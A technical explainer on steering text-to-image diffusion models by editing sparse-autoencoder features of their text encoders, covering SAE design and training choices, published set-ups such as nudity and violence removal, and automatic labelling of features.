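# Steering text-to-image diffusion models through sparse-autoencoder features of the text encoder, and labelling those features automatically

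## How a text-to-image model reads a prompt, and what a sparse autoencoder finds in it

A text-to-image diffusion model turns a written description, the prompt, into an image using two main parts. The text encoder converts the prompt into vectors, which are lists of numbers. The denoiser starts from random noise and refines it step by step into an image, guided by those vectors. Stable Diffusion, Flux and Google's Imagen all work this way. Steering through sparse-autoencoder features changes the image by changing the vectors that the text encoder passes to the denoiser, without retraining either network.

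Given the prompt "portrait of a chef in a busy kitchen", a text-to-image model might draw a chef of about thirty. We then run it again with the same prompt and starting noise, but add a certain vector to the text encoder's output. If the edit works, the second picture shows much the same chef in much the same kitchen, forty years older. Adding half as much should give a middle-aged chef. The vector belongs to a feature, one unit of a small extra network called a sparse autoencoder (SAE). In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) found a feature in Stable Diffusion 1.4 that makes people look older and labelled it "elderly". Other features added sunglasses or an anime style. In *SAEdit*, Kamenetsky, Dorfman and colleagues (2025) aged people in Flux images with a direction built from a few features. They reused the starting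 noise, so the edit alone accounts for the difference between the pictures before and after.

### From prompt to image

The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words ("cube" may become "cu" and "be"). The text encoder then produces one vector for each token, and these vectors form the text embedding. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the embedding has 77 vectors of 768 numbers each. The model pads shorter prompts to 77 tokens and truncates longer ones.

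The two text encoders that recur in this work are CLIP, which OpenAI trained on images paired with captions, and T5, which Google trained on text alone. *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (Saharia, Chan and colleagues, 2022) compared the two encoders for Imagen. The encoders scored about the same on simple captions, but human raters preferred the T5 images on a harder set of prompts. Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux use both. Among newer models, Qwen-Image instead takes its embedding from a vision-language model, as *DiTailed* (2026) notes, and FLUX.2 takes its embedding from a large language model.

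A token's vector depends on the whole prompt, so "chef" gets a slightly different vector in every sentence. The denoiser uses less of that context than one might expect, according to Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues (2026) in *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think*. They replaced each token's vector with an average of that token's vectors from unrelated sentences, keeping only the word's identity and its position in the prompt. Stable Diffusion 3 and two Flux models still produced images that a vision-language model rated on par with the originals, even for prompts such as "a white box on a black box". The denoiser itself seems to determine which adjective goes with which noun. A single word's vector is therefore a sensible place to edit an attribute, but the edit can't fully control where the attribute ends up, because that depends partly on the denoiser.

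The text embedding enters the denoiser through attention. In the older denoisers, which are U-Nets (a type of convolutional network), the mechanism is cross-attention, in the form that Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, set out. Write e_j for the vector of token j, and h_i for the denoiser's internal vector at position i of the image. Three trained matrices turn these into a query q_i = W_Q h_i, a key k_j = W_K e_j and a value v_j = W_V e_j. Position i then receives a weighted sum of the values:

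Σ_j a_ij v_j, where a_ij = softmax_j(q_i · k_j / √d)

Here d is the length of the query, and the softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. A part of the image where a face is forming may put most of its weight on "chef", while the background may put more on "kitchen". The key and the value both depend on the token's vector, so editing that vector can change where in the picture the word acts as well as what it contributes there.

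Newer denoisers are transformers, and most use joint attention, which *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024) introduced with Stable Diffusion 3. Text tokens and image patches form one sequence, with separate weight matrices for each type, and every element attends to every other. The text and image keys are concatenated as K = [K_text; K_image], and the values are concatenated the same way. Each cross-attention layer in a U-Net receives the same text embedding, but under joint attention the text vectors change from block to block as they take in information from the image, so an edit sets only their initial values. Stable Diffusion 3 also gives its denoiser a pooled vector, a 2,048-number summary of the whole prompt, which stays the same if only the token vectors are edited.

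The image starts as a small array of random numbers. Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of the picture, one eighth as long on each side, so a 512 × 512 image begins as a 64 × 64 grid. At each step the denoiser estimates the noise in the current array z_t, given the text embedding c, and a sampling rule removes some of it. This often takes a few dozen steps, after which a separate decoder expands the array into pixels. Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux use rectified flow, a variant that follows straighter paths from noise to image and uses the text embedding in the same way.

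Rombach and colleagues trained their text encoder together with the denoiser. Stable Diffusion instead used a pretrained CLIP encoder and kept it frozen, meaning that its weights stayed fixed. Saharia and colleagues also froze their encoder, partly because they could then compute every embedding once and store it. Steering keeps the whole image model frozen, including the denoiser, so only the SAE has to be trained. One SAE can also serve several image models if they share a text encoder.

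### Guidance and the negative embedding

Image models rarely use the denoiser's estimate as it stands. They exaggerate the effect of the prompt with a technique from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training, the method replaces the prompt with an empty placeholder ∅ at random, in about 10% of cases for Imagen, so that one network learns to denoise both with and without a prompt. During generation the denoiser runs both ways at every step, and the sampler combines the two estimates:

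ε̃ = (1 + w) ε(z_t, c) − w ε(z_t, ∅)

The same formula can be written as ε(z_t, c) + w [ε(z_t, c) − ε(z_t, ∅)]. The bracketed term is the difference the prompt makes, and w sets how much of it to add again. With w = 0 there is no guidance. Saharia and colleagues use w for the quantity written here as 1 + w, so in their notation w = 1 means no guidance. They found that a larger weight makes images match their prompts better but also makes them oversaturated and unnatural.

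The second run doesn't have to use an empty prompt. Many systems let the user supply a negative prompt, which describes what to avoid, and use its embedding in place of ∅. *Normalized Attention Guidance* (2025) writes the formula this way, with a positive and a negative condition. The negative embedding is the text embedding used in the second run, whether or not the prompt is empty.

Some steering methods also edit the negative embedding. Olson and colleagues push it away from a feature and push the prompt's embedding towards that feature. As a rough estimate of the effect, suppose that adding λ times some direction to the prompt's embedding changes the denoiser's estimate by λg. Guidance turns this into (1 + w)λg. If the method also subtracts the same amount from the negative embedding, and the denoiser responds to it in the same way, the total becomes (1 + 2w)λg. At w = 6.5, editing both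 embeddings gives 14λg, while editing only the prompt's gives 7.5λg. Values of the steering strength λ are therefore not comparable between papers that edit both embeddings and papers that edit only the prompt's.

### What wording alone cannot do

Typing "elderly chef" is enough for many purposes, but Kamenetsky and colleagues point to two weaknesses of prompts. The first is that a prompt cannot set an exact intensity. A user can ask for "a slight smile" or "a wide grin", but there is no word for a smile 40% of the way between them. The second is that rewording a prompt often changes the face, the clothes or the background along with the intended attribute.

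The pipeline helps explain the second failure. Adding a word shifts every later word by at least one position, and Spingarn and colleagues found that position is one of the two things the denoiser relies on. The encoder also recomputes the other words' vectors in the new context, and because attention weights add up to one, any weight on the new token leaves less for the others.

The guidance scale w is adjustable, but raising it strengthens the whole prompt at once. Blending the embeddings of two prompts, one with the attribute and one without, allows control over the attribute's intensity because the two can be mixed in any proportion. When Kamenetsky and colleagues tried this with T5, though, some edits were too weak and others changed parts of the scene that should have stayed the same. Continuous control is therefore easier to get than a direction that represents one attribute and little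 else.

### What the autoencoder does

A single one of the 768 coordinates almost never stands for one attribute, such as age. Single coordinates tend to be polysemantic, which means that they respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that a space of 768 dimensions has only 768 directions at right angles to one another, yet prompts mention many thousands of things. The space can hold far more directions that are nearly at right angles, and their small overlaps do little harm if only a few attributes are present at a time. An attribute then corresponds to a direction that runs across many coordinates, so each coordinate takes part in many attributes.

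Olson and colleagues measured this in DINOv2, an image encoder. They checked which units respond to a complete category of objects, such as whales or woodwind instruments, and to nothing outside it. None of the 61,440 raw coordinates came within 1% of a perfect match. Of 491,520 SAE features, 479 did, compared with 6 of the same number of random directions. However, the test used pictures rather than prompts, and only about one SAE feature in a thousand passed it.

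An SAE looks for such directions without being told what they are. It takes a single token's vector x, of length d, and computes n activations, with n larger than d. The ratio n/d is the expansion factor; Kim and Ghadiyaram (2025), in *Concept Steerers*, used values from 4 to 64. Their SAE has two steps:

z = TopK(ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc))

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

The encoder subtracts an offset b_pre from the token's vector x, multiplies by the matrix W_enc and adds a second offset b_enc. ReLU then sets negative results to zero, and TopK keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero. Each column of W_dec is the decoder direction of one feature. The decoder rebuilds the vector as x̂, the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by its activation, plus b_pre. Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to reduce the squared reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖². If k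 is 32, the SAE has to rebuild each token's vector from at most 32 directions. It does this best if those directions match things that recur across prompts, but the loss doesn't require them to match anything a person could name.

A toy case shows the arithmetic. Let x have two numbers, and let there be three features with the decoder directions

- neon: (1, 0)
- winter: (0, 1)
- elderly: (0.6, 0.8)

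Suppose the offsets are zero, the rows of the encoder are the same three directions, and k = 1. For x = (3, 4), the encoder computes 3 for neon, 4 for winter and 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5 for elderly. TopK keeps only the 5, and the decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), which is exactly x. Neither coordinate alone is enough to identify the feature as elderly. For example, a first coordinate of 3 could equally come from a neon prompt.

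Now steer. Start from a purely neon vector, (2, 0), and add the elderly direction with strength λ = 5. The result is (2, 0) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (5, 4). Both coordinates have moved, though only one attribute has changed. In general the edit is

x_steered = x + λ w

where w is the feature's decoder direction. A negative λ pushes the attribute out.

Passing (5, 4) back through the SAE gives activations of 5, 4 and 6.2. Only the largest, elderly, is kept again, so the decoder returns (3.72, 4.96), an error of (1.28, −0.96). The reconstruction no longer includes neon, and elderly has an activation of 6.2 although the edit added only 5, because the two directions overlap. A larger k and a trained encoder reduce such errors, but real SAEs still have some.

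### Other losses, and features that never activate

Earlier SAEs had no TopK step. They used ReLU alone and added a penalty on the sum of the activations, the L1 norm:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + μ‖z‖₁

The penalty discourages having many features active, and μ has to be tuned until roughly the desired number remains. It also shrinks every activation, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, give as a reason to prefer TopK. For one feature with true strength a and a decoder direction of length one, the loss is (a − z)² + μz. This is smallest at z = a − μ/2, so the SAE underestimates the strength of every attribute. TopK avoids this and sets the number of active features directly. Gao and colleagues also found that, in language models, TopK reconstructed vectors more accurately than ReLU with the same number of active features.

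Features can still become permanently inactive under TopK, because a feature that never makes the top k gets no training signal from the reconstruction loss. Gao and colleagues count a feature as dead if it has not activated in 10 million tokens. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of their features died. They reduced this to 7% in their largest SAE, which had 16 million features, partly by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and partly by adding an auxiliary loss.

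Kim and Ghadiyaram use the same auxiliary loss for text encoders. At each training step they take the error e = x − x̂ that the active features leave behind, and have a set of dead features (256 in their case) produce an approximation ê of it. The full loss is

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖e − ê‖²

with α = 1/32. The dead features now receive a training signal, and it pulls them towards whatever the live ones miss. In the toy case the leftover error was (1.28, −0.96). Had the winter feature been dead, this loss would have pulled its direction towards (0.8, −0.6), which is where the missing part of the vector lies.

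Several variants of the SAE are in use:

- **Gated SAEs**, which Olson and colleagues tested alongside the ReLU and TopK types, decide in one step whether a feature is active and in another how strongly.
- **BatchTopK** applies the limit to a whole batch of vectors instead of to each one, so some tokens can use more features than others. After training, a fixed threshold takes over.
- **Matryoshka SAEs** must also rebuild the vector from the first few features alone, then from a larger set, and so on. This encourages the most important features to come first.

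The auxiliary loss does not always eliminate dead features in these variants. In tests on synthetic data, *SynthSAEBench* (2026) found that when only about 15 features could be active at a time, BatchTopK SAEs kept many nearly dead features, and Matryoshka SAEs kept even more.

None of this is specific to text. The same training works on vectors from inside the denoiser, as in *D-Scope* (2026).

### CLIP score and FID

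The CLIP score is one of two automatic measures used in nearly all the experiments on steering. It is the cosine similarity between CLIP's vectors for an image and a text, sometimes multiplied by 100, and a higher score means a closer match. Saharia and colleagues warn that CLIP is poor at counting, so a picture with the wrong number of objects can still score well.

The Fréchet inception distance (FID) measures how much two sets of images differ, usually a set of generated images and a set of real photographs. It compares the mean and spread of the features that an image-recognition network extracts from each set, and a lower FID means the sets are more alike. Because FID is computed over whole sets, it cannot be used to score a single edited picture. Saharia and colleagues also caution that it does not fully match how people perceive quality.

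## Choosing a layer and training texts, and training the autoencoder

Anyone training an SAE for steering has to decide where in the text encoder to read the vectors, which tokens to keep, which texts to use and how many features to allow. Published set-ups differ on all four, and only a few papers compare alternatives.

Training the autoencoder takes little compute, because it needs texts but no images. Tian, Nan and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE for removing celebrities and artists' styles in 56 minutes on one data-centre graphics card (*Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing*). Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE for editing faces on a single consumer card (*All-in-One Slider for Attribute Manipulation in Diffusion Models*).

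### Encoder and layer

A text encoder is a stack of layers, each of which updates every token's vector. The CLIP encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 12 layers, and the T5-XXL encoder in Flux has 24. An SAE can take the vectors after any layer as input. If the edit is made at an intermediate layer, the remaining layers process it before it reaches the denoiser.

Kamenetsky and colleagues read the final output vectors of T5-XXL because the denoiser uses them at every step. An edit to these vectors reaches the denoiser unchanged and stays on its token. If the edit is made at an earlier layer, attention in the remaining layers can spread it to other tokens. This spread is a drawback when only one of two people in a picture should age, but it may help with a style that should affect the whole image.

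Most of the others use a layer shortly before the last. Olson and colleagues used the penultimate layer of Stable Diffusion's text encoder. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) also used the penultimate layer in *Model-Agnostic Gender Bias Control for Text-to-Image Generation via Sparse Autoencoder*. They note that this layer's output is rich in meaning and that image models often pass it to the denoiser. Kim and Ghadiyaram used layer 10 of 12 for nudity and violence, layer 11 for photographic styles, and layer 23 of 24 in T5-XXL. Tian and colleagues used an earlier layer, 8 of 12, which worked best in their tests.

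Kim and Ghadiyaram also trained an SAE on each of five layers and used each one to remove nudity, then violence. They measured the attack success rate, the share of prompts whose images still showed the unwanted content. For nudity, they used I2P, a set of 4,703 real user prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images. Without steering, Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced nudity for 17.8% of them. For violence, they used 750 prompts from Ring-A-Bell, a benchmark built to get past defences against unwanted content.

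| Layer (of 12) | Nudity: attack success rate | Violence: attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.85% | 85.46% |
| 6 | 1.72% | 82.13% |
| 8 | 0.45% | 83.86% |
| 10 | 0.36% | 43.73% |
| 12 | 1.02% | 43.86% |

Layer 8 is almost as good as layer 10 for nudity, but only slightly better than layer 4 for violence. Layers 10 and 12 differ by about one image in 750 on violence. A late layer is therefore a sensible default, but the best one depends on the attribute, so two or three are worth testing.

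SDXL has two CLIP encoders, with 12 and 32 layers. Ye and colleagues joined each token's 768 numbers from the first to its 1,280 numbers from the second, so their SAE takes vectors of 2,048 numbers. This works because both encoders split a prompt into the same tokens. Wu and colleagues edited only the larger encoder, so the denoiser still received unedited output from the smaller one.

Ye and colleagues compared four pairs of layers on three edits (old, smile and makeup). A vision-language model rated the edited images out of 5, and a face-recognition model scored how well the edits preserved the person's identity. The pair of layers 11 and 29 averaged 4.202 for the rating and 0.698 for identity, while layers 11 and 25 averaged 4.185 and 0.718. These differences are small and favor different pairs, so the comparison gives little reason to prefer either one.

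Layer numbers are easy to get wrong when copying a set-up, because code usually counts from zero. Ye and colleagues' comparison lists the first pair as 10/28. Tian and colleagues call their layer the 8th but give its name in the code as "layers.8", which would normally be the ninth.

Combining encoders worked less well for Stable Diffusion 3.5, which has three. Olson and colleagues trained an SAE on the combined output, treating each position as a sample. Many of its features had no clear meaning, and they found the model much harder to steer than version 1.4. One possible reason is that the SAE had to describe two unrelated kinds of vector. The model concatenates the two CLIP vectors at each position, pads the result with zeros to the length of a T5 vector, and places the T5 vectors afterward in the sequence. Kamenetsky and colleagues trained on T5 alone, and their edits worked in Stable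 Diffusion 3.5. A separate SAE for each encoder looks like the better choice unless the encoders' tokens line up.

### Every token, or one per prompt

Most of these SAEs treat each token's vector as a separate sample, which suits steering because steering often edits the vectors of individual words. It is best to leave out padding, as Kamenetsky and colleagues do. A prompt such as "Portrait of a chef in a busy kitchen" fills only about ten of the 77 positions in Stable Diffusion 1.4, so if padding were included, most of the SAE's training samples would be padding. The marker at the start of the prompt is no more useful in CLIP, because each token attends only to itself and to earlier tokens, so the marker's vector is the same for every prompt.

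The end-of-sentence token is the first position at which CLIP has processed the whole prompt. Wu and colleagues trained only on that token, using one vector from each of 257,478 short biographies. They wanted to capture associations between gender and profession that a whole sentence carries even when no single word expresses them.

The drawback is that the SAE is never trained on the vectors of ordinary words, but Wu and colleagues apply it to the job word, such as "nurse", when they steer. An SAE may reconstruct vectors poorly if they are unlike its training data, so it would be useful to know the reconstruction error on job words. Their ablations compare ways of computing the edit and do not show whether training on every token would have worked better. Training on every token is the safer choice when the edit will act on individual words.

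A third possibility is to treat the whole prompt as one long vector. *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations* (2026) does this with the T5 embeddings in Stable Diffusion 3.5, which total about 1.3 million numbers per prompt. Each direction then spans every position in the prompt, and the same word produces a different pattern when its position changes.

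### Training texts, and what counts as discovery

Kamenetsky and colleagues used by far the largest collection, 12 million texts with about 800 million tokens. Two million were prompts that people had typed into Stable Diffusion, taken from DiffusionDB, and the other ten million were captions describing people.

Ye and colleagues instead began with a list of 52 facial attributes, including age, bangs, freckles and wearing a necktie. They wrote several phrases for each, such as "old man" and "very young person", and combined them with prefixes such as "a photo of a beautiful". This gave 1,000 texts per attribute, or 52,000 in total. They trained the SAE on 400 million tokens. Even if all 77 positions count, the texts contain only about four million vectors, so training must have used each one about a hundred times.

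This list gives every attribute equal space, whereas general prompts may seldom mention sideburns, for example. The prefixes also pair each attribute with many kinds of people. This matters because an SAE may learn a single feature for two attributes that always occur together in its training texts. If every old person in the texts were a man, one feature could cover both age and sex.

Neither SAE receives any labels, and in that sense both discover their features. But the list of attributes largely determines which features Ye and colleagues' SAE can learn. Nearly all the variation in their texts comes from the 52 attributes and the prefixes, so the SAE must represent these to rebuild the vectors. A "smile" feature shows that the SAE has separated one of the listed attributes from the others. Such an SAE is unlikely to reveal that the text encoder also has a direction for neon lighting.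 For photographic styles, Ye and colleagues trained on a separate list of 40 styles. Kim and Ghadiyaram also began with 40 styles and had ChatGPT write about 100 prompts for each.

Ye and colleagues report that their SAE can also edit attributes absent from its training data, such as "Chinese" or the face of Barack Obama. This is weaker evidence of discovery than it seems, because the training prefixes included "black", "asian" and "arab", so race was not new to the SAE. For a celebrity, they pass the name through the text encoder and encode the resulting vector with the SAE's existing features. Obama's appearance comes from the image model, so no SAE feature has to represent him.

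Kim and Ghadiyaram's result is closer to discovery. They trained an SAE on the I2P prompts, which were collected for their inappropriate content, and could still steer images towards "winter" and "full shot". Nobody had chosen these attributes, but the prompts happened to contain such words. But here too, the edit starts from a typed phrase and may combine many features, so its success does not prove that a "winter" feature exists.

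*Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations* trains an SAE on about 1,500 prompts that combine chosen concepts, and reserves ten dimensions for each concept. The user therefore knows in advance what each group of dimensions stands for, but the SAE doesn't discover any concepts beyond those chosen.

The choice of texts therefore depends on the purpose. A list is enough to make sliders for twenty known attributes, but finding attributes that nobody thought to list requires a broad collection of prompts and a way to interpret the features afterwards.

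Some texts should also be kept out of training and saved for testing. Kim and Ghadiyaram trained and tested their nudity SAE on the same I2P prompts, so that test does not measure how it handles new ones, but they also tested it on other prompt sets. Tian and colleagues trained their celebrity SAE without the 10,000 DiffusionDB prompts that they later used to look for side effects.

### Number of features and sparsity

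The table lists the published set-ups. Wu and colleagues give only expansion factors, so the feature counts listed for them are each factor multiplied by the length of the encoder's vectors.

| Work and image model | Encoder and layer | Training texts | Features (expansion factor) | Active features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and Ghadiyaram, Stable Diffusion 1.4, unsafe content | CLIP, layer 10 of 12 | 4,703 I2P prompts | 3,072 (4) | 32 |
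| Same, photographic styles | CLIP, layer 11 of 12 | about 4,000 prompts on 40 styles | 49,152 (64) | 64 |
| Same, SDXL-Turbo | two CLIP encoders, layers 11 of 12 and 29 of 32 | I2P prompts | 32,768 (16) | 64 |
| Same, Flux | T5-XXL, layer 23 of 24 | I2P prompts | 65,536 (16) | 64 |
| Kamenetsky and colleagues, Flux and Stable Diffusion 3.5 | T5-XXL, final output | 12 million prompts and captions | 65,536 (16) | 300 |
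| Ye and colleagues, SDXL | two CLIP encoders, layers 11 of 12 and 29 of 32 | 52,000 texts on 52 facial attributes | 32,768 (16) | 128 |
| Wu and colleagues, Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 | CLIP, penultimate layer, last token only | 257,478 biographies | 24,576 (32) | 32 |
| Same, Stable Diffusion 2.1 | same | same | 49,152 (48) | 32 |
| Same, SDXL | larger CLIP encoder, same layer and token | same | 81,920 (64) | 64 |
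| Tian and colleagues, Stable Diffusion 1.4, celebrities and artists | CLIP, layer 8 of 12 | 57,000 texts: names in templates, and captions | 524,288 (683) | 64 |
| Olson and colleagues, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | CLIP, penultimate layer | "a large corpus of text prompts" | not stated | not stated |

Kim and Ghadiyaram's smallest SAE has 3,072 features with 32 active, while Kamenetsky and colleagues' has 65,536 with 300 active. The difference is smaller relative to the size of the vectors they reconstruct. The first SAE reconstructs CLIP vectors from Stable Diffusion 1.4, which have 768 numbers, so it uses one active feature for every 24 numbers. The second reconstructs T5-XXL vectors, which have 4,096 numbers, so it uses about one for every 14.

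One reason for the difference is how each method edits the embedding. Kim and Ghadiyaram add a decoded vector to the original embedding, so it does not matter how well the SAE reconstructs the prompt. Kamenetsky and colleagues change the activations and replace the token's vector with the decoder's output. Any reconstruction error then directly affects the image, which favours using more active features. However, this can spread one attribute over several features.

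The number of active features in the table applies to training. Kim and Ghadiyaram remove the TopK step when they steer, because they found that it discards small activations that matter for image quality and for removing the concept. Wu and colleagues do the same. Edits in both papers can therefore use far more than 32 or 64 features at once.

Kim and Ghadiyaram also varied the expansion factor on the nudity task, using layer 10 each time. The attack success rate was 0.36% at a factor of 4, and 0.51%, 0.47%, 0.49% and 0.53% at factors of 8, 16, 32 and 64. They describe the differences as minor but call 4 the most effective. Over 4,703 prompts, that is 17 images for the smallest SAE and 22 to 25 for the others. Counts this small can easily vary by four or five by chance, and another training run might put the sizes in a different order. Kim and Ghadiyaram tuned the steering strength on the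 SAE with factor 4, which may have favoured it.

The test gives no reason to use a larger SAE for removing nudity. It reveals little about how cleanly single features separate attributes, because the edit combines many features. A larger SAE could still help with rare attributes or with features that need individual labels.

A very large SAE could also come close to memorizing its training data instead of learning directions that recur across prompts. Tian and colleagues' texts yield about 20 tokens each, or roughly 1.1 million vectors in total, which is about two for each of their SAE's 524,288 features. That SAE has about 805 million weights, nearly as many as the denoiser of Stable Diffusion 1.4, but the extra computation takes only 0.22% of the time needed to generate an image.

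### Training settings

All five papers that give their settings in detail use an auxiliary loss to reduce dead features. Four weight it at 1/32, and Ye and colleagues raise the weight to 0.1 to cover more attributes. Learning rates vary more, from 0.00005 (Tian and colleagues) to 0.003 (Kamenetsky and colleagues). Kim and Ghadiyaram use 0.0004, as do Ye and colleagues.

Kim and Ghadiyaram also rescale every decoder direction to length one after each update. Otherwise, the SAE could halve a direction's length and double its activation without changing the reconstruction, so activations of different features would not be comparable. With this rescaling, an activation of 5 always adds a vector of length 5 to the reconstruction. Wu and colleagues initialize the offset b_pre at the geometric median of the training vectors, a central point that outliers barely affect, so that the features only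 have to represent differences from a typical vector.

Kim and Ghadiyaram report training for 10,000 steps with batches of 4,096 tokens, which comes to 41 million tokens, but they also give a total of 400 million. Anyone reproducing their training will therefore have to choose its length. Ye and colleagues use the same batch size and reach 400 million tokens in 97,656 steps.

### Checks before steering

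Three checks can catch a poor SAE before anyone blames the steering method.

The first is the reconstruction error on texts that the SAE has not seen. A useful form is the share of the variation that it fails to rebuild:

Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − x̄‖²

Here x̄ is the average vector. A perfect SAE scores 0, and one that always returns the average scores 1. The test texts should resemble the prompts that users will write, since an SAE trained on faces may do badly on landscapes. It also helps to score attribute words separately, because the average error can be low even when an attribute is lost. In the earlier toy case, the SAE rebuilt the steered vector with a squared error of only 6% of the vector's squared length, but the neon feature was gone.

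The second check is the share of dead features, which needs to be counted even when training uses an auxiliary loss to revive them. Gao and colleagues call a feature dead if it has not activated for 10 million tokens. That threshold is too long for a collection of one million tokens, where one full pass over the texts is the natural window. If many features are dead, the SAE has fewer working features than its nominal size suggests. Features that activate on almost every token are also suspect, because they cannot represent a particular attribute.

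Finally, the SAE should reconstruct the text-encoder activations for some prompts without any edit, and the denoiser should generate an image from both the original and reconstructed activations, using the same starting noise. Any difference between the two images comes from reconstruction error, which guidance amplifies just as it amplifies an edit. To avoid such damage, Tian and colleagues bypass the SAE for prompts that do not seem to contain the concept they want to remove.

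This last check matters most for methods that replace the embedding with the decoder's output. Kamenetsky and colleagues write that a strength of zero recovers the original embedding, but their formula recovers it only up to the reconstruction error. For this check, the SAE should run in the same mode as during steering, with or without TopK.

### Reusing an SAE, and newer text encoders

Image models have used only a handful of text encoders, so an SAE can often be reused across models. Kim and Ghadiyaram give this as a main reason for working on the text embedding. Kamenetsky and colleagues demonstrated such reuse by applying the same edit directions in Flux and Stable Diffusion 3.5 without retraining. Their measurements and user study cover Flux, but for Stable Diffusion 3.5 they show only example images.

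An SAE transfers to another image model only if the text encoder has the same weights and the vectors come from the same layer, although several of these papers call their method "model-agnostic". Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 meet this condition. Ye and colleagues had to train a new SAE for Flux, and Kim and Ghadiyaram used separate SAEs for Stable Diffusion 1.4, SDXL-Turbo and Flux. The steering strength also needs new tuning for each image model, because denoisers respond differently to the same change. If a model has several encoders, an SAE for one leaves the others' vectors unedited. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, the vectors from two CLIP encoders still represent the original prompt and work against an edit to T5.

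Every SAE in the table reads vectors from CLIP or T5, so none can be used with newer open models such as Qwen-Image and FLUX.2, which use neither. The training recipe would stay the same, since the newer encoders also produce a vector for each token, but the choice of layer and the steering would need new tests. An SAE built to study a language model could be reused if the image model uses the same language model and reads the same layer.

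## Labelling the features automatically

The features of a trained SAE are numbered directions, with no labels to show which one concerns age and which concerns neon light. Each feature needs a name before a user can look up "elderly" and steer with it.

One way to label a feature is to collect the inputs that activate it most strongly, which for a text encoder are words in their contexts, and look for what they have in common. Another is to raise the feature, generate images and describe what changed. For example, a hypothetical feature might activate on "grandmother", "retired" and "wrinkled", and its input-based label would be something like "old age". Raising it while generating a picture of a chef in a kitchen might give the chef grey hair, or it might leave the chef unchanged and add knitting to the table. The words alone are not enough to predict which. An effect-based label would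 mention the grey hair or the knitting, which is what a person needs to know for steering. However, generating images to find these labels takes far more computation than running captions through a text encoder.

### Labels from activating inputs

In *Interpreting and Steering Features in Images* (2024), an early project on CLIP, Daujotas labelled features mainly from their inputs. The SAE used vectors from CLIP's image encoder rather than its text encoder, with one vector of 1,280 numbers for each of 1.4 million ImageNet pictures. Kandinsky 2.2, a diffusion model that accepts such vectors as guidance, turned edited vectors back into pictures. About 58,000 of the 163,840 features activated on at least one picture. Some represented dog breeds, times of day or emotions, and one represented the presence of two of something.

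Google's Gemini wrote the labels. Daujotas gave it some of the pictures that activated each feature most, together with an "icon", which is a standard template picture regenerated with the feature set to 7.5 times its highest activation in the data. The labels were therefore based on each feature's effects as well as the pictures that activated it, and the icons helped when those pictures were confusing. A human reviewer rated 63% of 200 randomly chosen labels as good or great. In a separate sample of 200 icons, 88% clearly showed the feature's effect. Icons that stayed close to the template mostly belonged to features for things like text or fine compression artefacts. The two percentages measure different things, but they suggest that Gemini's labelling was less reliable than the steering.

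To edit a picture, Daujotas encoded its vector, changed some activations, decoded the result and added back the reconstruction error. If only feature i changes, from z_i to z′_i, everything else cancels:

x′ = x̂′ + (x − x̂) = x + (z′_i − z_i) w_i

Here x̂′ is the decoder's output after the change, and w_i is the feature's decoder direction. Adding the error back makes the edit equivalent to adding a multiple of w_i to the original vector. This mattered because the SAE explained only 88% of the variance in the vectors, and pictures made from its uncorrected reconstructions looked worse. With the correction, users could change the time of day, alter the number of subjects or move a subject from one photo to another. The evidence for this is examples and informal user tests.

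One reader who tried the demo found a feature for casual photos of trans women in nice dresses. Gemini had labelled it "Harmful stereotypes", which is a judgement about the pictures rather than a description, so nobody looking for the feature would find it by that label.

*Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning* (Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues, 2025) used a similar method on Flux's denoiser. A vision-language model was given several images with the feature's activation overlaid in blue, and wrote one description for all of them. The same model then checked individual images against that description to score the label. One feature activated on anime-style pictures, but raising it had an effect only with the prompt "A cartoon", not with a prompt like "A person". The label "anime" correctly describes the images that activate the feature, but it would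 mislead a user who wanted to turn a portrait into anime.

Such a label can misdescribe even the inputs that activate a feature, because a feature doesn't always activate on the token or image patch that causes the activation. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, traced activations in CLIP's image encoder back to the parts of the picture that caused them. One feature seemed to represent an open mouth, but its activation also depended on the eyes and nose, so "roaring face" was a better label. The same error can occur with text encoders, because each CLIP token attends to the tokens before it. A feature that activates on "man" in "an elderly man" may be responding to "elderly", but a list of its top words would suggest the label "man".

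### Labelling by effect

Olson and colleagues built a pipeline that names the features of a text encoder by what they do to the image. For Stable Diffusion 1.4 it works as follows:

1. Run captions from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with descriptions written by people, through the text encoder and the SAE. Record each feature's activation on each token.
2. Match the activations to the words, and keep the features that activate on nouns, adjectives and adverbs. This leaves about 10% of all features.
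3. Take prompts from a collection of Midjourney prompts (Midjourney is a commercial image generator). Generate images without steering, and again with each remaining feature raised.
4. Show sample images, four in their experiments, to the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL. Ask for the most important keywords that distinguish the steered images from the originals.
5. Choose one of the keywords as the label, using inverse document frequency.

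The method uses activations only to select features for the third step, and bases each label entirely on the change in the images. A random sample of the labels was "bird", "desert", "neon", "abstract art", "cartoon character", "blonde hair", "sea", "elderly" and "creative expression". Olson and colleagues also checked labels against CLIP's image-text similarity.

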